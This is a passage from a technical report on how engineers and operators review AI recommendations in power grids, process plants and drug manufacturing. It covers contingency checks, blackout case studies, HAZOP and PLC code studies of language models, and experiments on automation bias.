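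Before blaming operators for not opening the history page, a supervisor should find out why they didn't. The page may take six clicks to reach, or the history may already be on a wall display, where viewing it isn't logged. The log also can't show whether an operator understood a display after opening it. If managers rated individuals by how often they opened the page, operators could satisfy them by opening it and closing it again.

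## Checking a recommended action in a grid control room

A grid operator has to do most of the checking before opening a line, because power shifts onto the other lines almost at once. By comparison, the operator who cuts steam to a distillation column has about 40 minutes to see whether the impurity is rising too fast.

The network also has many owners. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from NLR, the US national laboratory formerly known as NREL, shows the layers of a North American grid. Separate organisations run power stations, transmission lines and local distribution. Balancing authorities match generation to demand in their areas, and reliability coordinators oversee whole regions. An action that relieves one company's line may overload a neighbour's, and only the neighbour may know that a crew is about to work on the overloaded line.

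In North America, NERC requires the people who operate the high-voltage grid in real time to hold its certificate. NERC's standards give them authority to act, including by cutting off customers to protect the rest of the grid. They often give instructions to other companies by telephone, and the recipient repeats the instruction before carrying it out. The recipient can refuse an instruction that would be unsafe or would exceed equipment limits. An AI tool has no such authority, so if a dispatcher reads its recommendation to a power station, the dispatcher is the one giving the instruction.

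### What the tools recommend

Most recommendations for a transmission grid are of four kinds:

- Switching: opening or closing a breaker to move power onto different lines, which burns no extra fuel.
- Redispatch: lowering one generator and raising another by the same amount. This takes minutes and usually costs money, because the cheaper generator is the one that has to slow down.
- Voltage control: Gouverneur, in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, lists the manual options as switching lines, changing transformer settings, and connecting or disconnecting shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, and capacitors, which raise it. Generators and converter stations also adjust voltage automatically.
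- Outage scheduling: choosing when to take equipment out of service for repair, often weeks ahead.

By September 2025, utilities were already using AI to forecast demand and detect faults, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025). In Louisiana, Entergy used it on the local network to predict transformer failures and reroute power, reportedly preventing 536 outages. Fully autonomous control was still rare because of the safety risk.

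California's grid operator, CAISO, was running a trial of Genie, an assistant for outage management. CAISO's operators have to read many outage reports, many of them in free text, and work out how each outage affects the grid. Genie uses a language model and fixed rules to extract the important details and match them with system data. Its supplier, OATI, later held a panel with CAISO and others at a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* presents the discussion as field experience from working control rooms, though OATI, as the vendor, has an obvious interest in describing it that way.

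ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning could give operators real-time recommendations during critical moments. Tools that choose switching actions are mostly at the research stage. Stewart and colleagues describe studies of reinforcement learning for network switching, and neural networks that approximate the standard dispatch calculation much faster than the original software. Other laboratories are working on assistants that operators can question in plain language, such as Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* and NREL's eGridGPT.

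### Surviving the loss of any one element

Lightning, a fallen tree or a failed transformer can disconnect part of a grid without warning. Operators therefore run the grid so that it can lose any single line, transformer or generator and still keep everything else within its limits. Engineers call this rule N-1, where N is the number of elements in service.

For the load on a line, a simple approximation is:

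flow on line B after losing line C = flow on B now + d × flow on C now

Here d is the share of C's power that would move onto B. It depends on the network's layout, so a switching action can change both d and the present flows.

The approximation ignores voltage. A full power-flow calculation also works out the voltage at every substation, and control-room software repeats it every few minutes for a long list of possible failures. The operator compares each result with the rating that applies. A line has a continuous rating and often a higher emergency rating, which is the load it can carry for a short time, such as 30 minutes, before it overheats or sags too low.

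### A switching action that helps one line and endangers another

In this invented network, every line has a continuous rating of 1,000 MW. The North line is carrying 1,050 MW. An AI tool recommends opening a link between two substations, which would push some of that power onto other routes. The tool's display shows the North line falling from 105% to 92% of its rating and no other line above 100%.

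| Line | Now | Link open | Link open, Coast line fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 105% | 92% | 97.5% |
| Hill | 65% | 75% | 108% |
| Coast | 52% | 55% | out of service |

Opening the link would load the Hill line to only 75%, but the line would overload if the Coast line then failed. With the link closed, 40% of the Coast line's power would move to the Hill line after a failure, bringing its load to 650 + 0.4 × 520, or 858 MW. With the link open, 60% would move, bringing the load to 750 + 0.6 × 550, or 1,080 MW.

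An AI tool could miss this if its developers had trained it to relieve present overloads, or had shortened its list of failures to save time. The control room's own power-flow software would catch it within seconds by applying the switching action to the network model and testing every failure on the full list. Stewart and colleagues describe the same arrangement, in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it. The software should run this check before the recommendation reaches the operator, and the screen should show the worst result beside the benefit, because "105% to 92%" alone would leave out the most important fact.

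Whether 108% rules the action out depends on the Hill line's emergency rating. If the line can carry 115% for 30 minutes, the operator can accept the action, provided there is a plan to reduce the flow within that time. If the emergency rating is 105%, or 1,050 MW, the operator has to reject the action or combine it with another.

Doing nothing is also unsafe, because the North line is already overloaded. Suppose that each megawatt of generation moved from a northern plant to a southern one would lower the Hill line's flow after a Coast line failure by 0.4 MW. Moving 75 MW would bring that flow down to exactly 1,050 MW, and moving 100 MW would bring it to 1,040 MW, leaving a little margin. If the southern plant costs €40 more per megawatt-hour, moving 100 MW would cost the operator €4,000 an hour.

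The order matters too. If the operator opens the link first and the generators need ten minutes to adjust, a single failure during those ten minutes could overload the Hill line. Redispatching first avoids this, as long as the North line's emergency rating lets it carry 105% for that long. If a neighbouring company owns the Hill line, the operator should also call its control room before doing either.

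### Errors that both calculations share

The independent calculation protects against a mistake in the AI tool's reasoning, but not against a mistake in the data that the tool and the calculation both use.

Suppose the Valley line, which runs beside the Hill line, is out for repair. The calculation above took this into account. But if nobody had updated the network model, it would show the Valley line in service and able to carry part of the load. The share moving from the Coast line to the Hill line would appear to be 30% instead of 60%, and both programs would agree that the Hill line would be at 91.5% after the failure, when the true figure would be 108%.

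An operator may be able to find the error in the raw readings. If the model shows a line in service but its meters read zero, the discrepancy is worth a telephone call. The zero does not prove that the line is out of service, because it can also mean that a sensor is offline, as Stewart and colleagues point out. An assistant that summarises outage reports could introduce the same error by leaving out a sentence about the Valley line. If engineers then updated the model from that summary, the independent check would repeat the mistake.

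Line ratings are another shared input. If a damaged connector had reduced the North line's safe capacity to 900 MW and the database still showed 1,000 MW, both programs would show the line at 92% of capacity after the switching, when it would actually be at 102%.

Failures of this kind contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. AI advice did not cause it. The US–Canadian task force reported in 2004 that the regional reliability coordinator, MISO, had software for testing possible failures every five minutes. Shortly after noon, its results stopped matching the meter readings because the model showed a line in service that had tripped. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to fix the problem, then forgot to turn them back on. Later, another line outage missing from the model caused a similar mismatch. MISO had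 the tool fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the final cascade began.

At FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble started, the alarm software failed soon after 14:14. The operators did not know, so they took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped. The lines were carrying about 44%, 88% and 93% of their ratings, so a program comparing flows with ratings would have passed all three. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators trusted their screens and did not act.

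In a control room that uses AI advice, the screen should show when the alarm system and the power-flow software last ran successfully, and the AI tool should stop recommending switching actions if either is out of date. It should also stop if a neighbouring grid operator calls with information that contradicts the screen, until someone has explained the difference.

### A corrective action with a side effect

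An action can also do what the operator wants and still weaken the grid in another way. This happened in Spain on 28 April 2025, shortly before all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, concludes that several factors combined to cause the blackout. AI advice did not cause this blackout either.

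In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol to damp the swings. According to S&P Global, they reduced the flow between the two countries, changed the operating mode of a direct-current link and connected more lines in southern Spain. The swings died down, but these measures also left the high-voltage lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

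The voltage was still within its permitted range at that point, but the operators had used up some of their room for dealing with a further rise. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some shunt reactors were out of service because operators had disconnected them minutes earlier, when the swings were pulling the voltage down. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff didn't have time to connect the rest by hand, as the system required.

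The voltage began to rise quickly at 12:32. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW over the next two seconds. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:19, the Iberian grid was losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

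The panel does not blame the damping measures alone. It also lists solar and wind plants that did not respond to voltage, conventional generators that gave too little support, and a very small gap between Spain's upper voltage limit and the level at which generators disconnect. The operators could hardly have ignored the swings. But the case shows that a reviewer can ask the wrong question about a good action. A reviewer who checked only line loading would have favoured the damping measures, since they gave the lines more spare capacity.

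An AI recommendation to reduce exports should therefore come with the predicted voltage at the most exposed substations, the reactor capacity still available and the time needed to connect it. In Spain, an operator with those figures might have started reconnecting reactors as soon as the swings ended. It is less clear that this would have prevented the blackout. The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have done so, but some generators also disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. A simulation that assumed they followed the rules would have been too optimistic because it would have kept them running.

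The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the loss of the Granada transformer. With readings arriving every four seconds, a typical rate for grid control systems, an operator would have seen five or six updates. Nobody can review a recommendation in that time. The panel recommends that grid operators automate their shunt reactors, which would explicitly remove human approval from one well-defined action. People can still review the reactor settings beforehand, and they can review slower measures such as changes to exports.

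### How much checking to keep

Utilities have few AI-specific rules to follow. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector and no standard way to test whether a tool is safe under all grid conditions. CIP-010 deals with cybersecurity, and the joint guidance of December 2025 is voluntary. Stewart and colleagues recommend NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations for its account of common pitfalls. They also cite a NERC report warning that people often assume an AI system reasons as they do.

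A bad recommendation from an AI tool may look like one a colleague would make. Idaho National Laboratory's *TAIGR* describes a testing programme, launched in 2025, that aims to find such plausible but incorrect recommendations before utilities rely on the tools. Training can also help operators catch them. PNNL's *Human Factors Research* describes simulator sessions at four utilities in which trainers stopped at intervals to question operators about the state of the grid. An operator who can answer without looking at the AI tool's summary is better able to notice when the tool is wrong.

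Stewart and colleagues advise utilities to match human oversight to the possible consequences. Software that writes text messages to customers about outages can run by itself, but a person should supervise AI that controls a transmission breaker. They suggest starting in shadow mode, where the tool makes recommendations for some months and nobody acts on them. Operators would then approve each action. The utility could move specific functions to closed loop once the tool had met a clear standard, such as being correct 99% of the time.

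A tool that made 20 recommendations a day and was right 99% of the time would be wrong about once every five days. The average can also hide poor performance in the conditions that matter most. If a tool made 300 recommendations in shadow mode and all were correct, the utility could be 95% confident that its error rate under similar conditions was below about 1%. But if only ten of the 300 came while a major line was out of service, the utility could only be 95% confident that the error rate in those conditions was below about 26%. It would need many more such cases, probably from a simulator, before it could rely on the tool when the grid was under strain.

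Stewart and colleagues also rightly recommend a rule-based check that stops a recommendation if it would break a limit. They add that utilities can relax such checks "as trust increases", but relaxing the single-loss check would be a mistake. Operators would come to trust the tool mainly on ordinary days, when few recommendations come near a limit and the check rarely blocks anything. The check takes seconds and costs almost nothing to keep, and it would be most useful on the rare day when the tool recommended opening the link in the example above.

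Their stronger argument is that refusing to use AI has risks of its own. Without it, they say, utilities may find faults more slowly and take longer to restore power, especially when a storm causes many outages at once. That is a good reason to give operators better tools, but not to remove a check. A utility that wants to remove one should have to propose it as a formal change, with the name of the person who approved it.

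## Reviewing changes to equipment, control code and factory recipes

A mistake in a new pipe, control program or recipe may stay hidden for years, so reviewers have to work out in advance what could go wrong.

### Tracing a new pipe through the plant's records

In this invented example, a separator in a gas plant runs at 40 bar. Gas flows from the top to a compressor, and liquid collects at the bottom. A level control valve drains the liquid into a drum that can withstand only 8 bar. The plant has to shut down whenever this valve needs repair, so an AI design assistant proposes a bypass line around it, with a hand-operated valve.

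The reviewer starts with the design basis, the record of the conditions and engineering codes behind the existing equipment. This record may show why the line has no bypass. If the level valve sticks open, the separator drains and high-pressure gas rushes into the drum. Engineers sized the drum's relief valve for this case. The level valve can pass 9 tonnes of gas an hour (t/h), and the relief valve can release 12 t/h.

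A fully open bypass would add 6 t/h. If someone left it open and the level valve then stuck, 15 t/h would enter the drum, more than the relief valve could discharge. An assistant with access only to the piping drawing would have no sign that the relief calculation depended on there being no bypass.

Engineers could fit a plate with a small hole that limits the bypass to 2 t/h of gas, for a total of 11 t/h. They would have to check that the hole still passes the normal flow of liquid. A larger relief valve would also work, but the pipes and flare beyond it would have to handle 15 t/h. Locking the bypass shut would be cheapest, but safety would then depend on people keeping a valve in the right position, as it did at Williams's Geismar plant. The reviewer also has to check the grade of steel, because gas cools sharply as it expands and some steels become brittle in the cold.

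### Working through "no flow"

The next step is the process hazard analysis. OSHA notes in Appendix C that a checklist works well for a stable process but may miss recent changes, so a new line usually needs a more thorough method. The most common is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British company ICI developed in the 1960s.

The literature review *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) describes how a HAZOP study works. A team divides the process into sections called nodes. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and level to identify possible deviations. For each deviation that could realistically happen, the team records the causes, consequences, safeguards and any further action.

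Suppose the team considers "no flow" while technicians are repairing the level valve. Liquid enters the separator at 12 cubic metres an hour and can then leave only through the bypass. Flow could stop if an operator closed off the level valve before opening the bypass, or if dirt had plugged the bypass during a year of disuse. The separator has 3 cubic metres of space between its normal level and the gas outlet, so the liquid would reach the outlet in 15 minutes. It could then wreck the compressor and release flammable gas.

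An AI-drafted worksheet might list two safeguards, a high-level alarm and a separate trip that stops the compressor. The team has to check whether both would work during the repair. If the alarm uses the same sensor as the level valve, and the technicians have disconnected that sensor, only the trip remains.

Opening the bypass before closing the level valve is the obvious remedy, but while both are open, liquid may leave faster than it arrives, and gas could then enter the drum. The team would find this problem under "more flow". The procedure therefore needs someone to watch an independent level gauge during the changeover, and the relief valve has to be adequate if that person makes a mistake.

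In the pre-startup review, someone checks that the plate is in place and has the right hole size, that the drawings show the new valve, and that operators have practised the changeover. A missing plate would not be noticeable in normal operation.

### How well language models write hazard studies

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same piping drawing and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, yet only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A scenario can use the right vocabulary and still connect a cause to a consequence it could not produce. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, and more than 20 of those would be invalid even at the highest validity rate in the study.

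The models also strongly favoured procedural safeguards. For the bypass, a model might recommend a lock and a warning sign instead of the restriction plate. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o and other models of its generation, so current models probably produce more valid scenarios.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on real hazard cases from the car industry and found a weakness in rating risks. Engineers there rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid it. A fixed table converts the ratings into a required safety level.

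The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but they often misjudged whether a driver could regain control. When the prompt included worked examples, they assigned no safety level to 14.9% of the hazards that needed one. When it also included instructions to reason step by step, the figure rose to 41.0%. These omissions are more dangerous than false alarms because a hazard with no safety level may get no further attention.

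All the cases involved one kind of car malfunction, so the percentages do not apply to chemical plants. But process engineers make similar judgements, such as whether 15 minutes is long enough for an operator to notice a rising level and act. A reviewer should make these judgements independently, then compare them with the AI's.

Checking takes much longer than drafting. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports producing about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. At three minutes a row, a team would need ten hours to review them. The results may also vary from run to run. The consultancy SynergenOG describes a pilot study in which the quality of the hazard analysis changed over three runs. A team can run the tool twice and examine any differences, but matching answers may contain the same mistake.

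### Who should analyse the hazards first

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers should not begin with the AI's list of hazards, because they would then spend most of their effort checking what is on it and would tend to doubt any hazard they thought of that the AI had left out.

Suppose engineers working alone would find 70% of the hazards and the AI would find 50%. If they worked separately and the hazards each missed were unrelated, together they would miss 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, and find 85%. Now suppose reading the AI's list first halved the share of hazards the engineers found on their own, to 35%. Together they would miss 0.65 × 0.5, or 32.5%, and find 67.5%, which is less than the engineers would have found without the AI.

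These figures are invented, and Siddique offers a theory but no experiment, so the size of the effect in a real HAZOP is unknown. The remedy is simple enough to adopt anyway. The team completes its own study and then asks the AI what is missing. This works only if managers still allow time for the team's study after seeing the AI draft one in minutes.

The calculation also assumes that the AI and the engineers overlook different hazards. If one AI drafts both a design and its hazard study, the mistakes in the two documents will often match. An assistant that misread the drum's pressure rating as 40 bar could propose the bypass without a restriction plate, and then miss the overpressure hazard when it wrote the study. A reviewer might take the agreement between the documents as confirmation. A second AI model would help only if it worked from the original records instead of the first model's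 summary.

Generating documents from a common source has the same limitation. Vyas and Mercangöz produce the piping diagram and the description of the protective logic from their simulator's definitions, and software checks that the documented logic matches the running program. This reduces the risk of an outdated drawing, but a wrong trip limit in the definitions would appear in the diagram, the description and the program.

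*Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes a tool that simulates the physics of failures such as a stuck valve or a loss of cooling and drafts HAZOP rows from the results. Equinor requires a human team to compare every node with the source drawing, examine simulations that failed, and confirm that the safeguards are independent of each other. The team also records its decisions separately from the generated text, so a later reader can tell which judgements people made.

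### Why working code can still be wrong

Many machines and process units run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeat a short cycle called a scan. In each scan, the controller reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 301 tasks in Structured Text, a common PLC language. It ran each generated program alongside a reference program and compared their outputs after every scan. Across four ways of generating the code, 84% of the programs compiled into a runnable form, but only 72% behaved correctly. When the models wrote the code directly, they passed 87% of the tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49% of those whose reference program had more than 80.

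Some errors last only a moment, but even a brief wrong output can start another sequence in a plant. One program was supposed to shift four stored bits by one place but copied the new value into all four. Its outputs were wrong for two scans, until a reset hid the mistake. Chen and colleagues examined 157 behavioural failures like this one. Checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34.

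*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects generated programs to simulated equipment, because comparing outputs does not show what the machinery would do. In one example, a program signals a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases, which involved one basic function, but in only 25% of hard cases, where independent jobs shared equipment. On the hard motion-control tasks, it broke a safety rule in 65% of runs. Four workflows that added planning, testing or repair steps did not consistently improve results. A current AI agent would probably do better, because newer models have since appeared and each model in the direct tests wrote its program in one attempt without tools. The simulation left out contact forces, and the researchers had not compared it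 with real machines.

Formal verification can cover more situations than a simulation. It uses mathematics to check whether a stated property, such as "these two valves never open together", holds in every state the program can reach. Someone still has to choose the right property. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which an AI workflow wrote both a program and the properties for checking it. The program would not release a part until it had confirmation that the next machine had received it, which could happen only after the release. The properties contained the same mistake, so the program passed its checks and then got stuck.

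### A pump that keeps running

This invented program is meant to stop a pump before it overfills a tank. The level sensor sends a current of 4 milliamps (mA) when the tank is empty and 20 mA when it is full.

```
Level_pct := (Signal_mA - 4.0) / 16.0 * 100.0;
PumpRun := StartRequest AND (Level_pct < 90.0);
```

The code compiles once its variables are declared. In a simulation with a working sensor, the pump stops at 90%. Formal verification would also prove that the program never runs the pump when `Level_pct` is 90 or more. But `Level_pct` is the level the program calculates, which can differ from the actual level in the tank. If the sensor wire breaks, the current drops to zero, the program calculates a level of −25%, and the pump keeps running until the tank overflows.

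A better version also checks that the current is plausible:

```
SensorOK := (Signal_mA >= 3.8) AND (Signal_mA <= 20.5);
PumpRun := StartRequest AND SensorOK AND (Level_pct < 90.0);
```

This version stops the pump when the wire breaks, but not when the sensor sticks at 12 mA, which is a plausible reading of 50%. The tank therefore also needs a separate high-level switch. If the start request is still on, the pump will restart as soon as a technician reconnects the wire, which could injure someone working on the pump. Stopping is also not always safe, since a pump that cools a reactor may have to keep running.

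Someone who knows the plant has to settle these questions, preferably before the AI writes any code. The answers become requirements and test cases that do not depend on the AI's interpretation. During commissioning, a technician can disconnect the real wire and see whether the pump stops.

### Changes to a safety instrumented system

If an overflow could cause a fire, the function that stops the pump may belong in the safety instrumented system (SIS), where changes need a separate, stricter review. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes a 2004 US standard that requires procedures to initiate, document, review, implement and approve any SIS change other than a like-for-like replacement. The international standard IEC 61511 also requires engineers to analyse how a modification would affect safety before anyone authorises it.

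One reason is that a fault in an SIS can stay hidden until the plant needs protection. Suppose either of two level sensors can shut down a unit, and false alarms are interrupting production. An AI system proposes shutting the unit down only when both sensors detect a high level. If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a high level, and the failures are independent, the present arrangement fails 0.01% of the time, when both sensors miss it. The new one would fail if either sensor missed it, about 2% of the time, or roughly 200 times as often.

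The real difference would be smaller, because a shared cause such as dirt can disable both sensors at once. But the plant would have fewer unnecessary shutdowns, so the change would look like an improvement in the production data until the tank overfilled.

Other safety decisions rely on the SIS. The team that studied the separator's bypass counted on the high-level trip to protect the compressor, so weakening that trip would undermine the team's conclusion. Engineers therefore have to revisit every hazard scenario that relies on the function and test the whole chain from sensor to valve after the change. The same applies if an AI system recommends a new trip limit, even if the limit looks like an ordinary setpoint on the screen.

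An AI adviser should not be able to write to the safety instrumented system (SIS). In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) recommends keeping protection layers independent of the language model and using deterministic safety logic, which always gives the same response to the same inputs. An engineer can still consider a change that an AI proposes to that logic, but an operator should not be able to accept it from the console.

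### Validating a new recipe

A mistake in a factory recipe can make the product defective without endangering the plant. The rules for medicines are strict because patients cannot see that a tablet is defective, and manufacturers can test only a sample, since many tests destroy the tablet. Manufacturers therefore have to validate the process, which means showing that its settings reliably produce a good product.

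Suppose an AI system recommends drying a batch of granules for 50 minutes instead of 60. Granules that are too damp could shorten the shelf life of the tablets made from them. The engineers first check whether 50 minutes is within the range that the company has studied and the regulator has approved. If it isn't, the company may also need the regulator's approval. The engineers then set the moisture limit and sampling plan before making trial batches, so that nobody can choose a more favourable test afterwards.

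Manufacturers have traditionally tested a process by making three full-scale batches in a row. Three passes alone are weak evidence, because a setting that spoils one batch in five would still pass all three about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). A manufacturer would need 59 straight passes to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of batches fail.

The measurements therefore matter more than the number of passes. If the limit is 2.0% moisture, three batches at about 1.2% are much better evidence than three at 1.9%. The engineers also have to consider the weather, since granules that dry in 50 minutes in January may still be damp after that time in a humid August. They can test the dryer with the most humid air it is likely to take in, and keep tracking moisture after approving the change. If the AI system sets a different drying time for each batch, the engineers have to validate the whole range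 of times it may set.

According to the software vendor Scilife, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter in April 2026 to a manufacturer whose quality unit had not adequately reviewed specifications, procedures and production records created by AI agents. The manufacturer had much wider failings, and the case does not show that AI caused them.

### The EU's draft Annex 22

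The EU plans to add Annex 22, on AI, to its good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines. It published a draft in July 2025 and has not yet adopted a final version. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the text as a draft in November 2026. Minutes from the European Medicines Agency, EMA (2026), give early 2027 as the planned publication date for the final version.

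The draft covers models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says manufacturers should not use continuously learning models or generative AI in critical applications, meaning those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft would therefore allow a fixed model to recommend the 50-minute drying time, but not a large language model, even if a person approved the recommendation.

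GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA is reassessing this exclusion after respondents to the consultation supported allowing generative AI. The EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert evidence.

*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that lifting the exclusion would make little difference, because language models would struggle to meet the draft's other requirements. For example, manufacturers would have to prove that their test data was independent of the training data, but they rarely know what a language model was trained on. Manufacturers could avoid this problem by testing the model on unpublished data from their own new batches. It would be harder to show that the model's explanation was the real reason for its answer.

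The trade site Pharma Now reports that a qualified person must always review the output when generative AI is used for non-critical tasks. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person will check its output, the draft would require the company to define that person's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the person's training and performance as it would for any other manual process. The person might have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is.

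## Why reviewers approve wrong recommendations

Trained reviewers approve wrong AI advice even when they know it can be wrong, so companies have good reason to monitor them, as the EU's draft Annex 22 would require. Psychologists call approving wrong advice a commission error, and it can happen in three ways.

Suppose the adviser on the distillation column recommends a steam cut based on an analyser that reads 10 ppm low. One operator approves it without opening the laboratory result. Another sees that the result disagrees with the analyser and decides that the laboratory must have made a mistake. A third reads the result but doesn't notice the disagreement.

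Requiring everyone to open the laboratory result before approving might have helped the first operator, but the other two had already opened it.

### One wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two experiments that recorded what people looked at before they approved a wrong diagnosis. In the first, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system controlled oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a component such as a valve or sensor failed.

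When an alarm came on, participants had to identify the fault and order the right repair, then control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. They also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared, so they couldn't give a fault their full attention.

The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. The first group worked without help. The second had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault, and the third had an aid that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid also carried out those actions once the student approved them, much like an AI adviser with an "approve" button.

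All the participants had trained for a day and passed a test. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. To check a diagnosis, participants clicked on a tank, flow meter or graph, which showed its reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough for most faults. The hardest faults also required two control actions to see how the system responded.

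The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours, then misdiagnosed the next one. Six of the 14 participants who received only a diagnosis (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, as did seven of the 14 who also received a list of actions (50%) and five of the 14 whose aid carried out the repair (36%). Thirteen of the 14 participants without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not too difficult for people with this training.

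Overall, 18 of the 42 aided participants (43%) made the error. With so few people, the true rate for similar students could plausibly be between about 29% and 58%.

An earlier aviation experiment had a similar result. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested 80 students in a basic flight simulator, and those with an automated aid had a much lower response rate than those who relied only on their instruments (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000).

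Designers might reduce the problem by having the software describe the situation without recommending an action. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, one with pilots and one on military command decisions, in which wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a specific action. Their own results show no benefit from giving less advice, but their groups of 14 were too small to rule one out.

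### Opening the right data and still missing the error

Manzey and colleagues had worked out which readings a participant needed to verify each diagnosis. Of the 18 participants who approved the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all of those readings. The other 11 had opened them all and approved the diagnosis even though the readings clearly contradicted it.

The time participants spent on each reading suggests why some missed the aid's error. While the aid was correct, they spent about as long on each reading as those who later caught the error. When the diagnosis was wrong, those who caught it slowed down to study the readings, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. The researchers call this failure "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

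Reading times alone can't prove this explanation, because someone who noticed the contradiction and dismissed it at once would also have been quick. The researchers ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, all using the aid that carried out repairs on approval. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked participants what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how those readings compared.

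Eleven participants approved the wrong diagnosis, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had opened them all, only one could correctly report the contradictory evidence, and that person could not clearly explain why they had followed the aid anyway. Three others said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which is what they would have seen if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower. The fifth could not recall how two of the readings compared. Of the 77 participants who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

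This is good but not conclusive evidence for inattention. Anyone who finds a contradiction has a reason to remember it, and someone who saw the low flow and explained it away might later remember it as normal. The direct evidence from these questions also comes from only four people.

Under either explanation, 11 of the 18 people who approved the wrong diagnosis in the 56-student experiment would have passed a check of which displays they had opened. Recording how long they spent on each reading would not have identified them beforehand either, because they differed from the others only once the aid was wrong.

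### Skipping the check

Incomplete checking was much more common in an earlier experiment with a version of the same simulator. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) analysed data from 23 engineering students and found that 74% followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid after it had diagnosed 11 faults correctly. The table compares the three experiments.

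| Experiment | Approved the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had not opened all the data | Of these, had opened all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% | 80% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, 56 students | 43% of those with an aid | 39% | 61% |
| Manzey and colleagues, 88 students | 12.5% | 55% | 45% |

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants who later approved the aid's wrong diagnosis had checked fewer of the relevant readings during the first nine faults. They opened 49% on average, compared with 89% for those who later rejected it. A supervisor with logs of these checks could have seen who was at risk before the aid failed.

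Manzey and colleagues mention another experiment with this kind of task in which only 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Error rates ranged from about one in eight to three in four among similar students doing similar work, so a plant should not assume that any of these figures applies to it.

People also checked less when checking took more effort. In the 56-student experiment, participants completed about 98% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93% when they needed three or four, and 91% when they also had to operate the controls. On those hardest faults, the group whose aid carried out the repairs completed fewer steps than the other two groups. Its members usually opened the readings but skipped the control actions.

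As the session went on, participants also opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary. This was reasonable in the simulator, where a few readings were enough to settle each diagnosis. In a real plant, it's harder to know which evidence is unnecessary. After a year in which the laboratory result always agreed with the analyser, an operator on the distillation column could easily stop checking it, and would then miss the first month in which the two differed.

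Reviewers are more likely to check a recommendation incompletely when they have other work to do at the same time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone doesn't overcome this.

### Seeing the contradiction and discounting it

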